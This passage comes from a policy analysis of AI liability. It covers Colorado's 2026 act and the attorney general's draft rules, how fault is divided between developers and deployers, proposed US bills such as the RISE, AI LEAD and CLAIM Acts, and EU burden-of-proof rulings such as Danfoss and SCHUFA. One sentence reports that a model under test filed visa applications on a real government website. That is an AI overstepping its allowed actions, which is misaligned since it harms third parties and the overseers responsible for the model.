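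The 2026 act is stricter about withheld information than the 2024 act. The 2024 act let developers keep trade secrets from customers without telling them that anything was missing. The 2026 act requires developers to notify a deployer when they withhold information the deployer needs for its own notices. A hospital or landlord notified this way at least knows what to ask about and can buy from someone else.

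### The attorney general's draft rules

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft that the attorney general's office published in August, would make it harder for developers to withhold information. They could withhold only trade secrets and legally protected information, and they would have to cite the legal authority for doing so and meet the disclosure duty in some other way that kept the secret. A company that builds another firm's model into its own product would have to obtain the original developer's documents, as far as it reasonably could, and pass them on to its customers.

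The draft's rule for deployers resembles the one for lenders who deny loans. After an adverse decision, a deployer would have to give the principal reasons, and citing "internal standards or policies" would not be specific enough. A deployer that could not explain them accurately would be in violation, even if its vendor's model was a black box. As with credit, the requirement would do more to make models explainable than to expose disparities.

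An interim draft followed on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) responded for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber's most direct objection was to a provision that would require deployers to name the sources of a model's data. The provision would also presume that deployers know the sources their vendors use, including those further up the chain. Crenshaw called this infeasible for companies with many vendors and asked the department to accept broad categories, such as "public records".

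This presumption has the opposite effect of a vendor-reliance defense. It treats a deployer that never asked its vendor as if it had asked and been told, so deployers will ask. The Chamber reasonably objects that data brokers may combine thousands of sources and refuse to list them to a small customer. Letting a deployer rebut the presumption by showing that it asked and was refused would meet that objection. Removing the presumption altogether, as the Chamber wants, would again reward deployers for not asking.

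The Chamber also opposed a second presumption, which helps decide whether the act applies. The interim draft would presume that a model's output materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that this "penalizes accuracy", since a careful reviewer will often agree with a good model for independent reasons. The deployer could rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, which only the deployer could have. Without the presumption, an applicant would have to prove how much weight the reviewer gave to a score, and an employer would be better off keeping no record of that.

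Business groups from technology, banking and other industries also complained of conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The attorney general had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw pointed out that this offer would not be binding. Consumer groups wanted stronger rules. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called the draft a positive step but told the department that deployers could use some of its provisions to evade responsibility. The statute itself may also let them do so, because it requires a deployer to supply details of the system and its data only to the extent that it receives the necessary information from the developer. The act requires final rules by January 1, 2027.

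### Shared fault in a worked example

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the 2026 act's liability rules have no counterpart in the 2024 act. When a model materially influences an unlawful decision, either the developer or the deployer may be liable under state discrimination law, and the court divides fault between them according to how much each is to blame. Complying with the act is no defense. Using the technology also does not "excuse, justify, or provide a defense to" liability for discrimination, so a company cannot defend itself by arguing that the model made the decision.

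In a hypothetical case, a developer tests its hiring model and finds that it passes 50% of men and 35% of women, largely because it penalizes career breaks. The developer leaves this out of the documents it gives customers. A Denver retailer buys the model, uses it as the developer intended and never compares the results for men and women. A group of rejected women sue both companies under state law and win $200,000.

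Under the 2024 act, the attorney general could have pursued the developer for hiding a known risk and the retailer for skipping its impact assessment and yearly check. Neither company would have had the presumption of care. Nor could either have used the affirmative defense, because the developer found the problem but didn't cure it, and the retailer never found it. Under the 2026 act, the developer has violated its disclosure duty, probably knowingly, so the attorney general could sue it without a cure period. The retailer's failure to test is not a violation, because the act doesn't require it to test.

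The retailer's failure to test can still matter in the women's lawsuit. The retailer will argue that it relied on documents the developer was legally required to provide. The women can answer that the retailer could have found the disparity just by counting who passed. The act does not specify what counts as fault, which is an awkward question in a disparate impact case because liability there has never depended on fault. The table shows how much the outcome changes between dividing fault 70/30 and assigning all of it to the developer.

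| Outcome (in thousands of dollars) | Developer pays | Retailer pays | The women receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 split, both companies solvent | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| 70/30 split, developer has only 50 | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| The same, with joint and several liability | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Not testing is no fault, both solvent | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Not testing is no fault, developer has only 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

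*Joint and several liability* lets a plaintiff collect the whole award from any defendant who is liable. The act leaves this rule in place wherever existing law already permits it. Without it, plaintiffs bear the risk that a start-up cannot pay its share.

The last two rows would in effect bring back a vendor-reliance defense. Dividing liability by fault, which lawyers call *comparative fault*, will excuse deployers who never checked for problems if courts decide that a deployer is blameless whenever its vendor kept quiet. Courts could avoid this by treating a failure to compare basic results as fault. The draft rules would help the plaintiffs here because they call for developers to explain how customers can monitor a system, including by analyzing aggregate data where appropriate. A retailer that ignored such instructions would find it harder to claim that it could not have known about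 a problem.

Dividing fault also partly fixes the weakness in the disclosure rule. If the developer had warned the retailer about the disparity and the retailer had used the model anyway, the retailer's share of fault would rise. A rise from 30% to 70%, for example, would save the developer $80,000. But the developer could give a useful warning only if it had tested the model. A vague statement that "results may vary between groups" should reduce the developer's share much less, since the draft rules require disclosures that give deployers a "meaningful understanding" of known risks.

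Even a small share of the liability can be enough to make a developer test its model. In the earlier illustration, an employer would pay for its own audit only if it expected to bear about 78% of the liability for a biased model, while 2% would be enough for a developer with 50 customers. Shared fault is therefore more likely to lead the developer to test the model once than to lead many employers to audit it themselves.

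The developer's incentive is weakened because it is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. A developer could try to narrow its liability by writing in the contract that customers must not use the score to reject anyone. But any one item on the list is enough, so a sales page promising automatic rejections should still bring that use within the rule. CoreLogic's advertisements for an "accept/decline leasing decision" would have been useful evidence under such a rule.

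The other limit is less certain because the act says that a developer "may be held liable" under state discrimination law, but also that it creates no new private right of action. A court could read the first phrase as extending the existing law to vendors, or merely as confirming that vendors are liable where that law already covered them. On the narrower reading, an applicant could still lose against a screening company because the landlord made the final decision, leaving no fault to divide between the company and the landlord.

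### Whether contracts can undo the division

One objection to any such scheme is that developers and their customers will reassign liability by contract, whatever the statute says. If the law makes the developer pay, the developer will raise its price or require customers to reimburse it. If the law makes the customer pay, the customer will demand a discount or an indemnity. On this view, how the law divides liability affects little besides the wording of contracts, because two well-informed companies will assign testing to whichever can do it more cheaply.

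The argument works best for large companies that bargain over terms. A small landlord accepts the vendor's standard contract, and even WinnResidential took on sole responsibility for using CoreLogic's reports lawfully. A vendor in that position can require every customer to indemnify it, and liability then gives it no reason to test.

Colorado's 2026 act voids such terms. No contract between a developer and a deployer may protect either from damages for its own part in a violation of state discrimination law. In the example, the developer could not make the retailer repay its $140,000. The Mondaq article *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189 Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* told companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately.

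The developer can still raise its price to cover expected damages, but unlike an indemnity, a higher price lets it keep what it saves by preventing harm. Suppose it expects to pay $20,000 in damages for each customer and adds that amount to the price. If testing then cuts its expected damages to $5,000, it keeps the other $15,000. Under an indemnity, the customer would get that saving. The ban therefore lets the companies shift the expected cost while leaving each with a reason to prevent the harm.

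The ban has a drawback because it also stops vendors from indemnifying their customers. An indemnity like the one FICO has offered gives the vendor more to lose and signals that it trusts its own model. In Colorado, a vendor can no longer promise to pay the retailer's $60,000. Banning only indemnities from customers to vendors would have preserved that signal, but it would also have let deployers stop worrying about how they used the model.

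Companies can also get around the ban in several ways. It covers only damages under Colorado's discrimination laws, so a contract can still shift liability for a federal claim, and plaintiffs often bring state and federal claims together. In a settlement, the companies might assign most of the money to the federal claim. The act also expressly permits insurance. If an insurer charges every developer the same premium, developers have much less reason to test. But an insurer that requires test results before offering cover could encourage testing more than the attorney general can.

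The act makes one exception. If a deployer uses a model in a way the developer never intended or sold it for, the developer may enforce an indemnity, as long as it met its own disclosure duties. A developer that hid a known limitation loses this protection, but one that never tested its model keeps it because it knew of no limitation to disclose.

### How mock jurors divide fault

A law that divides damages by relative fault depends on how people assign blame when a machine is involved. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied these judgments in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), using 199 Americans recruited online. Each participant judged two of four invented accidents involving generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam that faked a kidnapping.

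The experiment had three phases. Participants first divided fault by percentage among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person using it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the last phase, participants learned legal rules for converting fault into payments, and as they entered their percentages, a calculator showed what each party would pay. Two thirds of them, chosen at random, learned a rule with a sharp threshold, such as joint and several liability.

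In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI system some of the blame. When they had to reassign that blame, some of it went to the victim or the user rather than the deployer in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers measured it. In the last phase, participants rarely moved a party across a legal threshold after learning what that would cost. From this, Nguyen and colleagues argue that courts could impose joint and several liability on those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, with little risk that jurors would change their findings to avoid the rule.

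The result ranges from 27% to 73% depending on the definition of moved blame. Every participant learned that the AI could not bear fault, so the study had no comparison group to show how much people change their answers just because they are asked twice. Participants also decided alone, from a short written description, whereas real jurors hear lawyers and argue with each other.

The study's larger limitation for Colorado is that it treats the developer and the deployer as one party. Nguyen and colleagues leave the division of liability between them to contracts and settlements because, they argue, two corporations are well placed to negotiate it. Colorado's indemnity ban removes much of that choice, so a court will have to make the division that the study did not examine. The study's scenarios also involved victims who may have been careless, whereas a rejected applicant has usually done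 nothing except apply.

The 2026 act does not allow courts to assign a share of fault to the claimant unless existing law already does. Any blame that jurors would like to place on the model must therefore fall on the developer or the deployer. A deployer that never tested the model may receive only a small share if jurors see the model as the developer's product, and the developer may receive the small share if they see it as the deployer's tool.

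## Bills in Congress on whether developers or deployers should pay

Colorado's 2026 act leaves courts to divide liability between developer and deployer after harm occurs. The main proposals before Congress would settle much of that in advance. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from liability when licensed professionals use their products. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would make developers liable and let most deployers leave the case. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make developers pay for harm done by AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. A fourth proposal, from outside Congress, would protect developers that a private body has certified.

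| Proposal | Who gains protection | What earns it | Who remains liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (2025) | Developers, when a professional uses the product | Publishing documentation and keeping it current | The professional |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Deployers | A developer that is in the case and can pay | The developer |
| CLAIM Act (2026 draft) | Not even developers that took reasonable care | – | The developer |
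| Private governance (2025) | Certified developers, when users misuse the model | Certification | The user |

None of these bills is law. The two Senate bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, though sponsors often reintroduce lapsed bills.

### The RISE Act: immunity in exchange for documentation

Under the U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a developer would be immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. The term covers people who hold a license, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgment, such as doctors and lawyers. To qualify, the developer must provide three things:

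- A model card, which describes the training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards.
- A model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior. It includes the hidden system prompt, any "constitution" used in training, and the guidance given to human raters.
- Clear documentation for professionals about known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses.

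The developer must publish the first two before deployment and maintain them. It may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing at the time. The bill doesn't say who would check the justification, so a court would probably check it only after someone was hurt.

A developer that never tested its model would struggle to qualify for the RISE Act's safe harbor, because it would have no performance figures to publish. This is an advantage over Colorado's 2026 act, under which the developer of an untested model has no known limitations to disclose. But the RISE Act sets the required quality of a model card by comparison: "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers". A developer can therefore leave out results by race or sex if no peer reports them, though it may have to include them once one large developer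 does.

The immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. A developer can also lose it by failing to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a "new and material failure mode", but only if that failure causes a later harm. Suppose a developer discovers on March 1 that its dosing model recommends too much of a drug for small children, and does not update its documents. If a child is harmed on March 20, the developer is still immune unless its silence was reckless. The parents of a child harmed on April 10 can sue, but only if the missing update caused the harm. If the doctor never read the documentation, an update would not have prevented the mistake, and the developer could keep its immunity.

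The second trigger depends on discovery, so a developer that stops looking for failures after release never starts that deadline. Releasing a new version starts the other deadline, which limits the problem for products that change often.

### Can immunity buy transparency?

Lummis wrote that "we can't let labs write the rules in the shadows" in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. Her RISE Act leaves traditional malpractice standards in place. The theory is that professionals are already responsible for the tools they use, so they need information about those tools more than they need someone to share the blame. The other premise is that developers will supply that information if they get something valuable in return.

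The value of immunity depends on how much liability a developer expects. If publishing costs $200,000 in staff time and lost secrets, a developer that expects $500,000 in claims from professionals' clients will publish to get immunity, while one that expects $100,000 will not. The bargain therefore attracts developers with riskier products, whose documents professionals most need to see. But once a developer has published, reducing its product's errors no longer saves it anything in damages. Any remaining pressure to improve must come from customers who read the documents and choose a better product.

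Luan and colleagues' model suggests that holding physicians liable can lead a firm to improve its product if the physicians can see the product's accuracy for each group of patients. The RISE Act would keep professionals liable and make some of that information public.

Published figures may still leave out what a professional needs. In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a model that classifies skin lesions on 10,000 images. The model is right on 94% of the 9,000 images of light skin and 74% of the 1,000 images of dark skin, so its model card correctly reports an accuracy of 92%. For a dermatologist with equal numbers of light-skinned and dark-skinned patients, the accuracy would be about 84%, but she couldn't work that out from the card. The bill requires "performance metrics" but doesn't require them to be broken down by group. The system prompt wouldn't help her either, because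 it contains the developer's instructions to the model, not its accuracy.

Doctors are also unlikely to read a technical document between appointments, but the documents would be public, so a hospital's purchasing staff, a malpractice insurer or a university researcher could read them on their behalf and ask for the missing figures. By then, however, the developer would already have immunity. Requiring results for each major patient group as a condition of immunity would be a modest change to the bill and would fix most of this problem.

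The RISE Act was still before the Senate Commerce Committee as of June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*. The American Institute of Physics' bill-tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, listed no co-sponsors and no action after the bill was introduced.

### The AI LEAD Act: product liability for developers

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General sue AI developers in federal court on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty, and a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. On the last ground, a developer would be liable even if it took all possible care. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* quotes Senator Hawley arguing for the bill on the basis that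 parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures a child.

Two of the bill's definitions make ignorance a poor defense for developers. The bill counts "training, testing, auditing, and fine-tuning" as part of a product's design, so a plaintiff can argue that failing to test was careless design. The duty to warn covers risks that the developer knew about or should reasonably have foreseen. Colorado's 2024 act had a similar standard, which the state dropped in 2026.

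To win a claim of careless design, a plaintiff normally has to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Like finding a less discriminatory alternative, this is hard to do without access to the model. The bill eases the burden by dropping this requirement if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", and by letting a court infer a defect from the kind of incident that defects ordinarily cause.

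A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the product or intentionally misuses it. Using the product as the developer intended does not count as either. If the developer never specified an intended use, a court infers one from the market the developer targeted and how it distributed the product. A deployer that uses a licensed product in the ordinary way is generally not liable "solely by reason of ownership or use".

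That is a vendor-reliance defense, but it has a condition that HUD's 2019 version lacked. A court must grant a deployer's request for dismissal only if the developer is in the case, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay a likely judgment. If the plaintiff cannot recover from the developer, for instance because the developer is bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer may have to pay everything the developer would have owed.

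| A hospital's situation | Outcome for the hospital |
|---|---|
| It used the model as intended, and the developer can pay | The court dismisses it from the case |
| It used the model as intended, but the developer is bankrupt | It may owe the developer's full liability |
| It retrained the model for a purpose the developer never anticipated | It is liable as a developer for harm the product causes |
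| It changed the model solely to reduce a risk, and the developer can pay | The court dismisses it from the case |

Under HUD's proposal, a lender that persuaded its vendor to drop a harmful input could have lost its defense. The AI LEAD Act avoids this because it doesn't treat a change that only reduces a risk as a substantial modification. The stand-in rule also addresses the judgment-proof problem. A hospital that buys from a start-up with few assets may inherit the start-up's liability, so it has a reason to ask what testing the start-up has done.

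With a large developer, the hospital has no such reason. It can choose a vendor by its balance sheet, ignore the test results and still expect a court to dismiss the claim against it. This gives large vendors an advantage over small ones with better-tested models, as the phrase about industry standards in HUD's proposal would have done. The rule also leaves out problems that only the deployer can see. If the developer lets customers choose their own cut-off scores, even a harmful cut-off may count as an intended use.

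Dismissing the deployer could also make it harder for the plaintiff to get evidence. The deployer usually holds the records of how the model affected people, and once it has left the case, the plaintiff needs a subpoena to get them.

### Contract terms the AI LEAD Act would void

A developer could not use its contract with a deployer to waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm the product causes. The same ban would apply to the terms that developers and deployers impose on users, and courts could not enforce terms that violated it.

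Unlike Colorado's act, the bill doesn't mention indemnities from deployers to developers. A small clinic might still sign a contract promising to repay a developer's damages, and a court would have to decide whether that promise unreasonably limits the developer's liability. If courts enforced such promises, a developer could lose a lawsuit, have its customer cover the damages, and have no more reason to test than before. The bill does let a deployer that has paid in the developer's place recover the money from the developer, but that right is worth little if the developer is bankrupt.

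Defense lawyers object to the bill. Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) pointed out that its findings appear to refer to lawsuits over chatbots, in which no court had yet found anyone liable. The National Law Review questioned the fairness of applying the bill to lawsuits filed after enactment even if the harm came earlier. This objection is also strong on incentive grounds, since a developer cannot go back and test a model it sold three years ago. As of June 2026, PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as before the Senate Judiciary Committee.

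### The CLAIM Act: liability without proof of carelessness

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on October 7, 2026. Her news release on Targeted News Service describes it as a discussion draft, a text that a member circulates for comment before introducing a bill. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that their agents cause, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A third party could be someone who never bought or used the agent, such as a company whose network the agent broke into.

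The draft would hold a developer responsible even if it had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The plaintiff would not have to prove that the developer tested too little or ignored a warning. In Shavell's terms, this is strict liability. Strict liability suits opaque systems well because a plaintiff who cannot see inside a model has the most trouble proving what its developer should have done. A developer would also gain nothing by staying ignorant of a risk, since it would pay for the harm either way.

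The case against strict liability is that a developer controls only part of what an agent does. The customer chooses the agent's task and permissions and how closely to supervise it. If the developer pays for all the harm, the customer has less reason to choose carefully, unless the developer can charge careless customers more or refuse to serve them.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy took another approach in a bill introduced about a week earlier. It would make both developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable if they failed to reasonably limit their models' hacking abilities, so a court would have to decide what limits are reasonable.

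### Private certification with protection from lawsuits

In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that governments license private bodies to set safety standards for advanced AI and certify the developers that meet them. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. Governments would supervise the licensed bodies and could withdraw their licenses.

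The proposal tries to make the standard of care clear to developers before they release a model. Without it, they learn what counts as reasonable care years after release, from a jury with no technical training. A specialist certifier could specify the necessary tests in advance and revise the list as models change. Ball still wants to keep tort law, and a separate draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), set out to "clarify and reinforce the common law" as a way of governing AI.

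One reason to reject the scheme is that developers would choose their certifier, and if several compete, the one with the easiest tests may attract the most customers. This happened with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the sellers of securities paid for the ratings. The threat of losing a license would restrain certifiers, but often the government would learn that a certifier had been too lenient only after an accident.

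People who misuse a model often cannot pay for the damage. If a fraudster uses a model to empty someone's bank account, the developer may be the only solvent party the victim can find. The Institute for Law & AI had earlier told senators that existing law would not deter malicious misuse enough, and protecting developers would weaken that deterrent further. A developer that has passed the tests required for certification also gains no further legal protection by running others, whereas one that remains liable saves money whenever a new test prevents harm.

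The scheme would be easier to defend if certification required publishing the test results, because outsiders could then judge the certifier as well as the developer. If the results stayed private, the public would have to trust the certificate without seeing the evidence behind it or being able to sue.

According to The Fulcrum, a 2026 federal framework also says developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. It recommends against open-ended liability rules that might produce excessive lawsuits.

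### What the administration said in autumn 2026

The Trump administration has argued for liability instead of new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, consider existing liability laws more effective than new rules. But legal experts told Eastland that those laws may be too weak, and that few precedents establish whether a developer or its customer is liable for what an AI agent does.

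On October 9, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm. It acted after Anthropic reported that a model under test had filed visa applications on a real State Department website. The task force's statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a few days later the task force assigned an official to design a reporting process.

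By mid-November the task force was urging federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software vendor's news page. Companies would earn this safe harbor by disclosing what they know. It would give them a reason to report only if they otherwise expected a regulator to act, and the October statement contained no credible threat of that. The safe harbor also would not stop victims from suing.

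The Justice Department's December 3 guidance describes how prosecutors will judge companies that use AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that it "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular testing method or records. Prosecutors may give a company credit for a serious compliance program even if the program failed to prevent misconduct, and for detecting problems early and reporting them itself. Unplanned behavior by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable, but prosecutors will consider whether the company was willfully blind. A company that deliberately avoided learning what its model did would therefore be in a worse position than one that checked. Because the guidance leaves these decisions to prosecutors' judgment, companies cannot rely on it as they could on a statutory defense.

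### Which proposals would reach discrimination claims

Neither the RISE Act nor the AI LEAD Act mentions discrimination or would repeal the federal civil rights laws. An employer or landlord could still be sued under Title VII or the Fair Housing Act.

The RISE Act would matter mainly in health care, because a patient is the client of a learned professional and a rejected tenant is not. If a model gave wrong results more often for Black patients, the developer could claim immunity for those errors, leaving only the doctor or hospital to face liability. The bill also overrides state-law claims against an immune developer, so if a Colorado court assigned that developer 70% of the fault, the patient might collect only the other 30%. The immunity may not extend to a pure disparate impact claim, however. The bill covers outputs that are false, misleading or incomplete, and failures to do what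 the product promises. A score that predicts accurately but excludes more people from one group is arguably none of these.

The AI LEAD Act could give rejected applicants a new claim against vendors, because its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury". An applicant could argue that a carelessly designed screening model kept her from getting a job, but she would have to prove that the defect harmed her personally. In the earlier hiring example, the retrained model passed 50 people from the disadvantaged group instead of 36. She would need someone to run the retrained model on her application to show that she would have passed, and passing would only have gotten her an interview.

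The bill's dismissal rule removes the deployer from an "action", which the bill defines as a lawsuit under its own provisions on any theory of harm. If the plaintiff added a Title VII claim against the employer that deployed the system to the same lawsuit, the employer could argue that the court must dismiss that claim too. A court might well reject the argument, but a careful lawyer would file the discrimination claim separately.

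The CLAIM Act addresses harm by agents, so it would apply to hiring or housing only if its final definitions cover screening software and the losses of the people screened. The Hawley–Murphy bill concerns hacking. Private certification would protect a developer only against claims over misuse, so it would not protect the developer of a hiring model that an employer uses as intended. But the developer of a general model could ban its use for hiring, keep selling it to employers, and then call every biased rejection misuse.

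Two broader drafts could affect discrimination claims more than any of these. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, which would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. That could give deployers a reason to test the systems they use, and the law firm thought the draft might leave much general state law in place. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators' September 2026 draft combines a duty of care for AI companies with a provision overriding state AI laws. If that provision covered Colorado's 2026 act, applicants there could lose the right to learn which developer's product was used to reject them, and vendors could again require deployers to pay damages the vendors owe.

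## European rules under which a lack of transparency shifts the burden

The bills in Congress mostly settle which company should pay once a plaintiff has proved a case. European law also has rules for cases that outsiders cannot prove because they cannot see how a company reached its decision. Under several of these rules, the company loses unless it can explain its decision. The oldest comes from a 1989 dispute about pay at Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer.

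### Danfoss and the pay that nobody could explain

Danfoss added individual supplements to its employees' basic pay for mobility, training and seniority. Employees saw only the total, so no woman could tell which criterion had lowered her pay. According to Dawson's *Proving Discrimination*, a union acting for two of them found a 6.85% gap between men's and women's average pay but had no further evidence.

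The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), as it is now called, held that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and women in a relatively large group of employees earn less on average than men, the employer must prove that it does not discriminate. The judges reasoned that women would otherwise have no effective way to enforce their right to equal pay.

Danfoss could still win by justifying its criteria, as Úřad vlády ČR's *Judgment of the Court of 17 October 1989*, a case summary in a Czech government database, explains. If "mobility" meant willingness to work variable hours in different places, the employer had to show that this mattered for the specific job. If it meant the quality of someone's work and women consistently scored lower, the employer could not justify it, because the judges found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. An employer therefore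 has to know what a criterion measures in order to defend it.

EU directives later extended burden-shifting to discrimination based on race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. The Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to implement by June 2026, goes further. An employer that ignores its transparency duties, such as by refusing workers' requests for pay information, must disprove discrimination even if the worker has no statistics. The only exception is for clearly unintentional and minor infringements.

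LDO's *Algorithms artificial intelligence and discrimination* (2025), a report from Norway's equality ombud, argues for a similar rule for algorithms, under which deployers that skipped required assessments or disclosures would have to prove that their systems do not discriminate. The directive's preamble traces its own rule to *Danfoss*, but this overstates the ruling, since the Danish union still had to show a gap in average pay.

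### Does the rule reach a model the employer bought?

The reasoning in *Danfoss* does not depend on who designed the pay system, because a worker is just as unable to explain her pay if a vendor's model set it. LDO also argues that claims should be brought against the deployer, which cannot avoid its duties by using an algorithm.

But Danfoss could look up its own criteria, while an employer that bought a model may not be able to look up the model's. Malta's equality body, the NCPE, defends burden-shifting in *Why the shift in the burden of proof is essential* (2026) on the ground that the evidence is "under the control of the respondent". An employer does control its pay records, but it often doesn't control the weights of a vendor's model.

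Suppose a supermarket chain uses a model it bought from a vendor to set bonuses for 800 employees. Women receive €1,860 on average and men €2,000, and the chain cannot explain the difference. If *Danfoss* applies, the chain loses an equal-pay claim unless it finds out the reason. If the vendor reveals that the model rewards availability at night, the chain may be able to justify that criterion for warehouse staff who work nights, but not for cashiers who never do. The chain therefore has a reason to buy from a vendor that will disclose the model's criteria. HUD's 2019 proposal would have let a landlord use the same ignorance as part of its defense.

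The rule helps rejected job applicants less, because they rarely have any averages to compare. In *Meister v. Speech Design* (2012), a woman rejected for a job asked for the file of the person the company hired. The CJEU held that she had no right to see it, but that a company's refusal to give any information could count as evidence towards a presumption of discrimination. The CJEU took a similar approach in a Bulgarian case about an electricity supplier that had mounted meters six to seven metres up in a mostly Roma district. The supplier blamed tampering but gave the Bulgarian court no evidence of it, and the CJEU allowed that court to weigh this failure against the supplier.

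The words "totally lacking" also leave a way to avoid the rule. If a vendor published a vague list of factors, such as "experience" and "fit", its customers could argue that the system was partly transparent. The ordinary rule would still apply, but the worker would have to find other facts that suggest discrimination.

None of this puts the burden on the developer. Norwegian law can reach further because, unlike the EU directives, it bans participating in someone else's discrimination. LDO reports a case in which a company declined to extend a pregnant temp's assignment and her employment agency did nothing about it. The tribunal ordered the agency to pay her 25,000 kroner and the company to pay her 15,000. By the same reasoning, a developer that knew its model was harming a customer's applicants and stayed silent might be liable.

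### SCHUFA and the missing explanation

Data protection law gives Europeans a more direct claim against the developer of a score. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone unless they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Anyone subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

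The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal the factors or their weights. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. SCHUFA lost, although CoreLogic won in the Second Circuit with much the same argument about landlords.

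The German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision.

The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA could decline to explain the score because it had decided nothing. The lender would owe the applicant an explanation but would generally lack the information to give one. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty to explain it on SCHUFA, which knows how the score works.

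Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how lenders use it. If one bank refuses 97 of every 100 low scorers and another refuses 55, the same score might be a decision at the first bank but not at the second. SCHUFA would have to monitor how its customers use its scores to know which duties it has.

MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* suggests that the judgment could force several data providers to disclose the logic of their risk models and lead to a general requirement of explainability. Such a requirement would extend beyond credit, since an employer may draw just as strongly on a hiring score. But the ruling concerns only data protection. It neither made SCHUFA liable for discrimination nor excused the lender.

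### What counts as an explanation

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was good.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. Dun & Bradstreet provided no further information, and the city authority enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already complied. When she challenged that decision, a court-appointed expert said she should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges that produced the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could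 check whether the explanation was true.

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A company does not satisfy this right by handing over a complex formula, because few people could understand one. The complexity of a model does not excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result.

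That kind of explanation is easy to understand, but it can mislead if it varies only one input at a time, as in the earlier lending example. Like an American adverse action notice, it also does not show how the model treats different groups.

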